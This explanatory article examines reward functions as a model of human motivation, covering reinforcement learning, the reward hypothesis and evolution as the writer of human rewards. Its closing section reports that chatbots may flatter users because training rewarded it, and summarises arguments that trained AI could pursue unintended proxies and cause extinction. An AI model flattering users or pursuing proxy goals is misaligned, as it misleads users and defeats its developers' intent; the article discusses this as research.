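# Reward functions as a model of human motivation in AI research, and the objections to it

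## What a reward function is, and what AI researchers use it to say about people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. Actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule that assigns that number to each situation or action. For a machine, a programmer writes the rule. Many AI researchers hold that people learn in roughly the same way and that evolution produced their reward function, which assigns high numbers to such things as food and company and low numbers to pain. They use this model to explain what people want, and then to argue about what machines will want.

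Some critics object that this model reduces people to creatures that merely react to stimuli. Others think it misses the difference between being driven towards something and judging it worth having. The dispute arises partly because "reward" has at least five meanings in this literature, and partly because writers treat several separate claims about people as one.

Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that engineers took the term "reinforcement" from the psychology of animal learning, where it meant an event that makes a response more likely in the same situation. In the mid-1990s, neuroscientists borrowed from the engineers in turn, when they found that the firing of dopamine neurons, cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine, closely follows one of the engineers' learning rules. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, treats this as arguably the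 most significant link between the engineering and the study of the brain.

### How an agent learns from reward

In the standard model, time passes in steps. At each step the learner, or agent, takes an action in its current situation, or state. One step later it receives a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero, and enters a new state. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the rewards the agent can expect over the long run, which often means giving up reward now for more later.

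Later rewards usually count for less. The quantity that training increases is the expected value of a discounted sum:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives later rewards more weight.

For example, a forager at a bush can eat the berries or walk to a fruit tree. Eating the berries brings a reward of 4 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while walking to the tree brings nothing for two steps and 10 at the third.

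| Action | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Sum with γ = 0.5 | Sum with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the berries | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Walk to the tree | 0, 0, 10 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |

With γ = 0.5 the best policy is to eat, and with γ = 0.9 it is to walk. The best policy changes at about γ = 0.63. Only γ differs between these cases, so two agents with the same reward function can behave in opposite ways.

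In the table, the forager already knows about the tree. A learner that does not know about it has to build up a value function, which is its estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. "Value" here has no moral meaning. Haas illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high value because it leads to the drink.

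One common method for learning such estimates is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with what it has just found out, and the gap between them is the prediction error:

error = r + γ × (estimate for the new state) − (estimate for the old state)

The agent then adjusts the old estimate to narrow the gap. Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the forager closes each gap completely. On the first walk, the forager gets the fruit, and the estimate for the last stop before the tree rises to 10. On the second walk, the estimate for the stop before that rises to 9. On the third, the estimate for leaving the bush rises to 8.1 and overtakes the berries' 4, although no reward has ever come directly after leaving the bush. If the forager had eaten the berries once and then always picked the action with the highest estimate, it would never have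 found the tree, so a learning agent must sometimes try actions that look worse.

This forager is model-free, meaning it acts on stored estimates of how good its actions have been. A model-based forager would use a mental map of the terrain to work out the better choice before setting off.

### Five things called "reward"

In an algorithm, reward is the number r, and its definition does not refer to feeling. Barto allows any single number that evaluates the agent's behaviour. It might mark only success, mark only failure, or be a weighted combination of several criteria.

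In neuroscience, "reward" often refers to a teaching signal in the brain, usually thought to be dopamine. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes dopamine neurons as coding the prediction error, which in the forager's case is the whole right-hand side of the equation above, not just r. The number r may have no single counterpart in the brain, since many neural systems assess how good or bad events are.

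Felt pleasure is a third thing. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a retrospective by the theory's proponents, reports that in the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine made drugs, food and sex pleasant. But repeated drug use can sensitise the dopamine system, making it respond more strongly. If dopamine caused pleasure, addicts should then enjoy their drugs more and get by on smaller doses, and nobody thought this described addiction. Experiments on animals' reactions to tastes then led the proponents to doubt that dopamine produces pleasure.

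A reward can also be a prize or a payment. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* defines rewards as objects or events that produce approach, learning and positive feelings, and counts money among them. These three effects need not occur together. For example, when an employee receives a bonus they fully expected, it produces little or no teaching signal, according to the prediction-error account.

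The fifth sense, evolutionary fitness, is success in spreading genes. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* treats rewards as proximate goals that "tend to enhance survival and mating success". This is only a tendency, since a person who never has children can still lead a life full of reward in each of the other four senses.

Writers on both sides shift between these meanings. In Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert begins with dopamine as a source of enjoyment, moves on to reward functions, and later suggests that individuals act as if life were a reward system tuned for reproduction. The shift matters more in *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020), which argues that a reinforcement learning agent is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. Both maximise a sum, but the agent is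 a hedonist only if the reward stands for pleasure, and a utilitarian only if the sum includes everybody's pleasure. The formula specifies neither, so a programmer can just as well reward a robot for collecting empty cans.

### Five claims about people

The reward model of human motivation contains at least five claims:

1. Description: one can describe people's behaviour as maximising reward.
2. Learning: people's brains learn from a reward signal.
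3. Evolution: evolution wrote the reward function.
4. Wanting: people want reward.
5. Reduction: people's values are nothing more than reward.

Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, makes the broadest form of the description claim. His "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising a sum of rewards captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". He and three colleagues later extended the idea to intelligence in general in "Reward is Enough". Schultz defends the learning claim on neuroscientific grounds. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes combines the learning claim with the evolution claim in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. In philosophy, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* identifies desires with a state of the brain's reward system. Aronowitz (2024) opposes the reduction claim in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*.

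A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. The descriptive claim requires the fewest assumptions. Haas points out that economists have long treated people as if they maximised an internal quantity, without supposing that the brain contains one. Behaviour might fit that description without any learning during life, if natural selection favoured good fixed reactions.

The learning claim is about the mechanism behind human behavior, and AI researchers disagree about how much of that behavior it explains. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that animals use reinforcement learning only for things like motor skills. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the model helps him predict other people and himself, though this is only his impression. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder,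 by contrast compared human emotions to a value function, as *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* reports. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada (2026) thinks the claim that people are reinforcement learning agents deserves to be taken seriously, but calls it an open empirical question in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*.

A brain could learn from a reward signal that evolution only partly controls. In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but the taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation, and something has to turn that sensation into a reward. Haas reports two compatible suggestions about what does this. One is that evolved mechanisms do it for basics such as food and water. The other is that people set goals for themselves, such as getting married, and the reward depends on how close they are to the goal.

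Byrnes thinks every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from inborn drives. He asks the reader to imagine MuZero, a game-playing program, with a reward function that always returns zero. It would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. The example shows that a learner of this design needs some source of reward, but not how much of the human source is inborn. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) looks to social learning for part of the answer.

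Even if evolution determined the whole reward function, it would not follow that people want reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim. If a trainer rewards an agent for picking up trash, the training strengthens whatever in the agent recognises trash and seeks it out, so the agent may end up pursuing trash rather than reward. Sripada gives a human example, in which a child with an inborn liking for company and athletic display watches the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father and friends. After a while, the team itself triggers reward signals. Inborn rewards explain how he became attached to the team, but he cares about the Lions themselves.

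In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) offers a way to accept the learning claim and an inborn signal while rejecting the idea that people pursue the signal. He compares reward with sight. A signal from the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. He proposes that reward signals are likewise evidence about how good things are, and that a signal someone has manufactured is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. This is a proposal about how minds might work, and no experiment supports it yet, but the argument here requires only that it be coherent, which it is.

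The reduction claim can mean two things. It can mean that people pursue science, love and everything else only as means to reward, which presupposes the wanting claim. Or it can mean that a person's values are the brain's representations of reward and expected reward, whether or not the person wants reward itself. Aronowitz argues against a view of this second kind. Someone could hold such a view and still agree with Turner about what agents want.

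### What the objection attacks

De Font-Reaulx attributes the difficulty to two requirements that standard reinforcement learning places on reward. Reward must be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce, and it must be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. A single number can meet both requirements in a program, but the human signals simple enough to be inborn, such as those for calories or bodily harm, are poor candidates for what a mathematician or a parent is ultimately trying to get.

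A reward function specifies how good or bad each event counts as being for the purposes of learning, so it can help explain how someone came to pursue something. The general objection to using it as a model of human motivation is that valuing something involves more than this. A person who values honesty thinks it is worth having, can give reasons for that, can discover that the reasons were bad, and may stay honest when it no longer benefits her. She can also examine one of her own strong urges and conclude that she would be better off without it. A scientist offered a pill that produces exactly the brain signal of a great discovery, without the discovery, has a reason to refuse it that does not depend on the size of the signal. Even a complete and correct history of the rewards that shaped her would leave out what she finds valuable about the truth.

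If this is right, the reduction claim is false on both readings, and the wanting claim is false as a general account of human aims. The learning and evolution claims are unaffected, because a critic can grant that inborn signals produced the scientist's curiosity. In defence of the model, Sripada holds that deliberation, planning and self-control can all arise in a sufficiently complex reinforcement learning agent, so judging and giving reasons may themselves be products of reward. The dispute then depends on whether an explanation of how someone came to judge a thing worthwhile also establishes what that judgement is about and whether it is correct.

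The complaint about stimulus and response is an objection to the learning claim, and whether it holds depends on what kind of learning the brain does. A separate objection, to the description claim, is that a single number may be unable to rank everything a person cares about. This objection doesn't depend on evidence about the brain.

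## Whether a single number can express what a person cares about

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, a single sum of rewards can capture all of a person's goals. For someone who wants to finish a degree, stay close to her brother and tell the truth, one reward function would then have to weigh all three against each other in every situation she might face.

### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence all serve to collect reward, a claim they distinguish from the reward hypothesis in a footnote. They argue that the natural world is so complicated that doing well in it by almost any measure takes many skills, so an agent that does well enough must have those skills.

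"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. The squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need similar skills. It would also need language to predict messes from what people say and to encourage children to make less mess.

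Silver and colleagues think reward maximisation explains abilities better than treating each as a separate problem. Researchers usually train a vision system to label pictures correctly. For an animal, how harmful it is to miss a crocodile depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming, and turning its head to check takes energy. Both affect its reward, so a reward-maximising animal would take them into account. Likewise, an agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats more.

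This is a plausible account of what abilities are good for, but it gives less support to the further conjecture that trial-and-error learning would produce them all. Squirrels have had to find food in a complicated world for millions of years and have not learned to talk. Silver and colleagues can answer that an agent's capacity limits what it learns, and they do not guarantee how fast abilities would emerge. But in that case much of the explanation lies in the learner's brain rather than in the reward.

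Even if the conjecture is right, we can learn little from it about what people care about. The paper also describes an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might study tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. It would have many human abilities but care only about pebbles. Silver and colleagues infer that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. If so, nobody can work out from human abilities what the human reward is, or whether there is only one.

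Sutton has also applied the idea to people. In a 2021 interview, AIhub's *What is AI?*, he suggested that people may be "really complicated reward maximisers" and that this demeans them no more than consisting of atoms does. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reward depends on the task. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it is something like getting nuts. For animals in general it is avoiding pain and gaining pleasure, and he would add a reward for understanding the world better. A single reward function that combined these three would have to fix how much pain a given gain in understanding is worth.

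*Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a discussion between Sutton and Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training and whose actual reward is achieving her goals. In this usage, "reward" comes close to meaning whatever the athlete wants, which makes the hypothesis easier to accept but less informative.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe human life as one long stream of actions and observations, in which people adapt and work towards distant goals such as learning a language. They want AI systems to learn in the same way, from measured consequences. Their list of possible reward signals includes hunger, pleasure and pain as well as profit and exam results. They concede that a single signal like these seems unsuited to a machine that must serve many different wishes. Their solution is a neural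 network that takes in the user's goal along with many signals and outputs one number. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent still receives a single number, but the network has to represent how all the signals relate to what the user wants. Whether one number is enough then depends on whether a function exists that can do this.

### The conditions for a single reward

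*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out when a single reward function can express a goal. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since nobody controls exactly what happens, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. One reward function can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

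| Condition | What it requires | Who would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Someone who cannot rank a life in music against a life in law, and is not indifferent either |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | Someone whose preferences run in a circle |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she still does when both are mixed with the same chance of C | Someone who puts a special premium on certainty |
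| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A parent who would accept no risk to a child's life, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it | Someone who wants to help a friend move only if she has promised to |

The first four conditions guarantee a number u for the worth of each whole history. The fifth makes it possible to split that number into rewards for single steps:

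u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows it, and the discount γ(t) may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also had the theorem formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Doubling every reward would leave the ranking of histories unchanged, so the numbers have no meaning of their own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. On their account, a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences that the whole set of rewards expresses. The theorem therefore supports only the descriptive claim, and only for people whose preferences are consistent enough.

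Real people often break the conditions. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both sides, so by independence the preference should not change. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals differ from how they behave in pursuing them, and that their theorem concerns goals that can be expressed rationally. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it weakens the claim that actual people can be described as maximising a reward.

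Another defence is to redescribe the outcomes. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a certain million also has to live with having turned it down, which is worse than getting nothing when no certain million was on offer. If these count as different outcomes, the choices no longer violate independence. But if any difference may count as a new outcome, no choice could ever violate independence, which is one reason critics call the hypothesis empty.

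The theorem's definition of a goal also leaves out some things people care about. In its basic version, preferences range over what the agent observes and does. A woman may want her husband to be faithful, but her observations and actions could be the same if he deceived her perfectly, so this version cannot rank a life in which he is faithful above one in which he is not. Bowling and colleagues offer a second version in which the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent. This works for a robot, but a person's reward would have to depend on facts she never finds out, so it could not be a signal she receives.

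A person may also care about being someone who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers her one. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies leading to the same histories are equally good, so a reward cannot express this wish. The assumption is reasonable for defining tasks but less so for describing character, since people admire and despise each other for what they would have done.

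### Keeping a promise

The fifth condition causes trouble in everyday life. Suppose a friend asks Ana on Monday to help him move house on Saturday. If she says no, she would rather spend Saturday at home. If she promises, she would rather keep the promise. Now suppose the description of Saturday includes only the day, the friend and the boxes. Let H be the worth of helping and S the worth of staying home. After a promise, Ana's preference requires

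r(promise) + γH > r(promise) + γS

which means that H is greater than S. After a refusal it requires

r(refuse) + γS > r(refuse) + γH

which means that S is greater than H. No choice of numbers satisfies both. Using a different discount after the promise does not help, because a positive discount can shrink the gap between H and S but cannot reverse it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are many tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, or at most on the situation that comes next. It cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the situation records only the agent's position. In another example, with two rooms and two buttons, the agent must press a different button in each room. Any reward that makes both acceptable patterns best also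 makes it best to press the same button in both rooms, because the reward in one room cannot depend on what the agent does in the other.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial worlds, 200 at a time, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no matching reward. They also found an efficient procedure that produces a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. Some tasks had a suitable reward in each of several worlds, but no single reward that worked in all of them.

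In Ana's case, the solution is to include the promise in the description of Saturday:

| Situation on Saturday | Help | Stay home |
|---|---|---|
| Ana promised | 3 | −5 |
| Ana did not promise | 1 | 2 |

The reward once again depends only on the current situation, and it gives the right preference in both rows. But because 3 is more than 2, Ana does best by promising help that nobody needs, just so that she can keep the promise. Abel and Ho describe the same problem in a runner who rewards herself for each day's improvement. Unless she also penalises getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. Lowering Ana's 3 to 1 removes her incentive to make needless promises.

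This method is general. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions alone guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history, where the reward for a step is the amount by which it changes the worth of the history so far. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* both point out that such a reward requires memory. Just 20 promises, each open or settled, create more than a million possible situations. A learner that treated each situation separately would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could hardly learn by trial and error.

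Recording ordinary promises in the state that a reward function depends on is manageable, because a short list of open commitments can replace the full history. People remember what they have promised, and they do not relearn promise-keeping for each new friend. Other effects of the past are harder to summarise. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a theory in which a person can value the same plan for the future differently after a traumatic past than after an elating one.

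A reward function that accounts for promises also cannot explain why Ana holds her views about them, because whoever writes it must build those views in. Whether she is bound on Saturday depends on whether she was joking, whether her friend lied to get the promise, and whether he has since released her. The writer must settle all this before assigning the numbers. Such a reward also fails one of the requirements De Font-Reaulx identified, that reward be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce.

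A defender of the model can reply that promises belong in the value function. Ana's inborn rewards might concern only company and approval, and she has learned that breaking promises loses her both. This probably explains much promise-keeping. It is a weaker explanation of why someone would keep a promise to a dying man that nobody else heard, although a habit learned from other promises could carry over to this one.

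### Several rewards instead of one

Some researchers would rather give up the single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) cites Peter Vamplew and others, who in 2022 challenged the assumption that one reward is enough and warned that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. A more general reason is that people have many needs, which work on different timescales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours.

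Having several needs does not by itself rule out a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is critical of the hypothesis but accepts this, since a fixed formula can combine the drives and the description of the situation can include how hungry the animal is. But a weighted sum is often the wrong formula. Suppose three lives score as follows on work and family: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Many people would choose the balanced life, but if the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0, 0 and 16, so a single number can favour balance. However, the product depends on totals built up over a lifetime, so the agent again needs memory to keep track of them.

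Separate rewards also make it easier to adapt. Suppose one job offers 8 units of money and 2 of family time, and another offers 3 and 6. With equal weights, the totals are 10 and 9. If a child falls ill and family time counts double, they become 12 and 15. A parent who has kept the separate estimates can switch at once, but one who stored only the totals has to relearn what each job is worth. This is a good reason for a mind to track several quantities, even if it combines them into one number each time it chooses.

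According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas*, the real difficulty comes from drives that set minimum requirements. For example, an animal might want as much food as possible, provided that it does not lose water on average. Option A gives 2 food and no change in water. Option B gives 5 food but loses 1 unit of water, so the animal prefers A. Now each option is combined with a 50% chance of option C, which gives no food and adds 1 unit of water. The mixture with A averages 1 food, and the mixture with B averages 2.5 food with no loss of water, so the animal now prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward maximised on average can express the animal's goal. However, the example depends on a requirement that holds only on average. A real animal dies of thirst in a particular drought, and a reward function can express that with a large penalty for dying.

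An agent that assigns a finite penalty to an outcome will accept a small enough risk of it in exchange for any benefit. If a child's death counts as −1,000,000 and a small convenience as +1, the best policy accepts the convenience whenever the risk is below about one in a million. For a parent who would accept no added risk at all, no finite penalty is large enough. Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences need two numbers in strict order, with the agent comparing safety first and using the second number only to break ties. Few parents act this way in practice, since they drive their children to parties even though driving adds some risk. Strict priority seems to describe some rules people endorse better than it describes how they act.

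Other recent work abandons the single number. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress and proposes eliminating the reward function, mainly because maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues train agents on comparisons between pairs of outcomes and state that such comparisons can express some goals that single-number rewards cannot. Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

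### Goods that resist a common scale

Two numbers in strict order of priority still rank everything. Some philosophers doubt that people can rank everything they care about, and if people can't, their preferences violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes up this doubt from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. There may be no respect in which happiness and justice can be compared.

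Two other philosophers give reasons why a common scale might distort what it measures. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, such as loving a child, respecting a colleague and using a tool, and that someone who treats these as different amounts of one attitude misunderstands them. Joseph Raz argues that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend, so a person who would sell a friendship for the right sum does not have the kind of friendship other people have.

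Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Suppose a student cannot rank a career in music against one in law. If she were indifferent, the two would have the same number, and a slightly higher music salary would make her prefer music to law. Usually, though, she prefers the better-paid music career to the original one but still cannot rank it against law. No assignment of numbers fits all three judgements. Chang's own explanation is that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

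The usual reply is that choice forces a ranking, because the student has to do something and an observer can give the higher number to whichever career she takes. But a single choice doesn't show that she thought that career was better, since she may have just picked one. A series of such picks may also not form a consistent ranking. She might give up the better-paid music career for law because neither seemed better, and later give up law for the music career at its original, lower pay for the same reason. She would then have a career she ranks below the one she started with.

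She can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down, which again means adding history to the description. She can also adopt a ranking and keep to it. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under the remaining conditions, even when a person has gaps in her preferences, each option can be given a single number so that the numbers agree with every preference she does have. Choosing by these numbers would never go against her judgement. But it would also rank music against law, which she has not done, and different sets of numbers that fit her preferences equally well would rank them in opposite ways.

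## How evolution is supposed to have written the human reward function

According to the evolution claim, natural selection set the human reward function by favouring brains that treat some events as good and others as bad from birth. The argument is that selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, but no organism can work out which of its actions would do that. Organisms therefore inherit a tendency to pursue simpler things, such as sweet food, that were associated with reproductive success in the past. When the world changes, pursuing these proxies may no longer help organisms spread their genes, but they go on pursuing them.

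The idea that evolution "wrote" the human reward function is a metaphor. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) defends comparing evolution to a designer but warns against treating it as a being with purposes or as pure chance. Mutations are random, but which of them last depends on how well their carriers survive and reproduce, so designs improve without anyone directing the process.

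### From fitness to a sweet tooth

Page asks how a designer would build an agent for a complicated world. A list of instructions, one for each situation, can work in a simple video game, but a real animal almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. So it has to choose for itself, and it needs some standard of success to do so. If that standard were fitness, the animal would have to predict how every action would affect its reproduction.

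In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an animal that eats sugary food in autumn, stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. To see how eating sugar helps it reproduce, the animal would have to understand digestion, seasons and reproduction. Inclusive fitness is even harder to calculate, because copies of genes in relatives count too. A sister counts for half, since she has a 50% chance of sharing any given gene variant. Biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century.

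An animal with a taste for sugar does not have to calculate how eating fruit will affect its chances of reproducing. Its genes build a tongue that detects sugar and a brain that responds with reward. The preference can be inherited because sugar was worth having for thousands of generations, but the trees with the best fruit differ from place to place, so the animal learns which they are during its own life.

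Some invented figures show how a proxy can work for a very long time and then fail:

| Food | Sweetness | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 20 |
| Unripe fruit | 3 | 50 |
| Ripe fruit | 7 | 90 |
| Diet drink | 9 | 1 |

As long as there are only leaves and fruit, a forager that picks the sweetest food and one that counts calories make the same choices, so neither leaves more offspring. If a sweet tooth is easier to build than a calorie counter, the sweet tooth spreads. Once diet drinks are on sale, the forager with the sweet tooth picks them even though they have almost no calories. Contraception similarly separates the desire for sex from reproduction, because the brain produces pleasure whether or not sex could lead to a child.

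In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky concludes that organisms carry out adaptations that worked for their ancestors rather than aiming at fitness. *Adaptation executors*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, suggests a test. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Dieters know that this does not happen. Many people's wish for children seems closer to fitness, but it is also a proxy, since adopting a child can satisfy it and few men seek to donate sperm.

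Evolution might instead have given people a single wish for descendants and left them to work out the rest. Yudkowsky argues that an animal with this wish would eat even without hunger, if it knew that starving would prevent descendants. In his account, people have many separate desires because animals learned from reward for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. When such brains evolved, they planned how to get the existing rewards, which required only a small change. Replacing those rewards with one abstract wish would have required a redesign, and selection works through small changes that are each advantageous. People therefore ended up with "a thousand shards of desire", as he puts it. The order of events is well supported, since even insects learn from reward, but nobody has tested the judgement about genetics that a wish for descendants would have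 been so much harder to evolve.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a similar account in older terms. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he describes values as "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Selectors that evolved later tend to act further in advance of harm. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while sight and imagination let it avoid the thorn bush.

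Heylighen holds that these selectors are partly independent mechanisms that judge different aspects of a situation at once, and that the brain never combines them into one utility function. This is a claim about how the brain works, so it is compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which concerns only whether one function could describe the resulting preferences. But if Heylighen is right, "the human reward function" is shorthand for many mechanisms, each with its own history. He also holds that selection weeds out organisms whose selectors make systematic mistakes. That takes many generations and happens only if the mistakes reduce the number of offspring. Overeating, for example, became a common problem too recently for selection to have done much about it.

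### Searching for the best reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the argument into a definition that they could test on a computer. They distinguish the reward function r, from which an agent learns, from a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole life and plays no part in its learning. Let h(r, E) be the life history of an agent that has reward function r and lives in environment E. The optimal reward function is then

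r* = the r with the highest average F(h(r, E))

where the average covers the environments the agent might be born into, weighted by their probability. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F.

In their main example, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between environments but stay fixed for life. Eating removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at every step. A life lasts 75,000 steps.

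Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one produced the fittest agents:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents are hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04, even though water doesn't directly increase fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that agents kept drinking and ate too little.

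In principle, a reward for eating should have been enough, because the learning method that Singh and colleagues used finds the best policy for any reward if it has unlimited experience. But an agent rewarded only for eating has just 75,000 steps to learn that going to the water leads to reward after it walks back to the food. Its value estimates have to spread back along the whole route, as the forager's did on the way to the fruit tree. A small reward at the water speeds up this learning. This suggests that proxies compensate for the learner's limits, and that a better learner would need fewer of them.

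Singh and colleagues also tested agents whose food came in boxes. In one version, no food appeared during the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still made hunger slightly less bad next to a half-open box, so the agents learned to open boxes before there was any food. Once food appeared, they could eat immediately, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open the boxes. An inborn liking for handling objects can therefore raise fitness even if it produces no food for a long time.

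These experiments show that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from fitness, but not that natural selection found the best reward for humans. Singh and colleagues could check every candidate in their set, whereas selection can only modify what already exists. They also built hunger and thirst signals into their agents, which in nature would have had to evolve. Finally, r* is best only for the environments included in the average. It may do badly in others, just as a taste for sweetness fails to lead to calories in a shop full of diet drinks.

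### What AI researchers infer about machines

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it step by step towards better scores. If selection for fitness produced people who do not want fitness, training for a score might produce machines that pursue something other than what their developers meant the score to measure. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call the training process the base optimiser, and they call the trained system a mesa-optimiser if it itself searches for ways to reach some objective. That objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In their comparison, evolution is the base optimiser and people are mesa-optimisers. In Astral Codex Ten's example, from *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution made the author hungry, and he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss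 cheese.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. They expect a superintelligent machine to pursue strange proxies for what it was trained to do, and to cause human extinction as a side effect. They compare today's AI systems with squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct, perhaps without knowing that this provides food for the winter. Chatbots that flatter their users may have acquired a similar impulse, because training often rewarded flattery. "Do what really helps" and "do what makes the user say it helped" both fit the training data, just as sweetness and calories both fit the forager's choices among leaves and fruit.

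Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the claim that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want under other conditions. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like sucralose, an artificial sweetener, or that peacocks would like giant tails.

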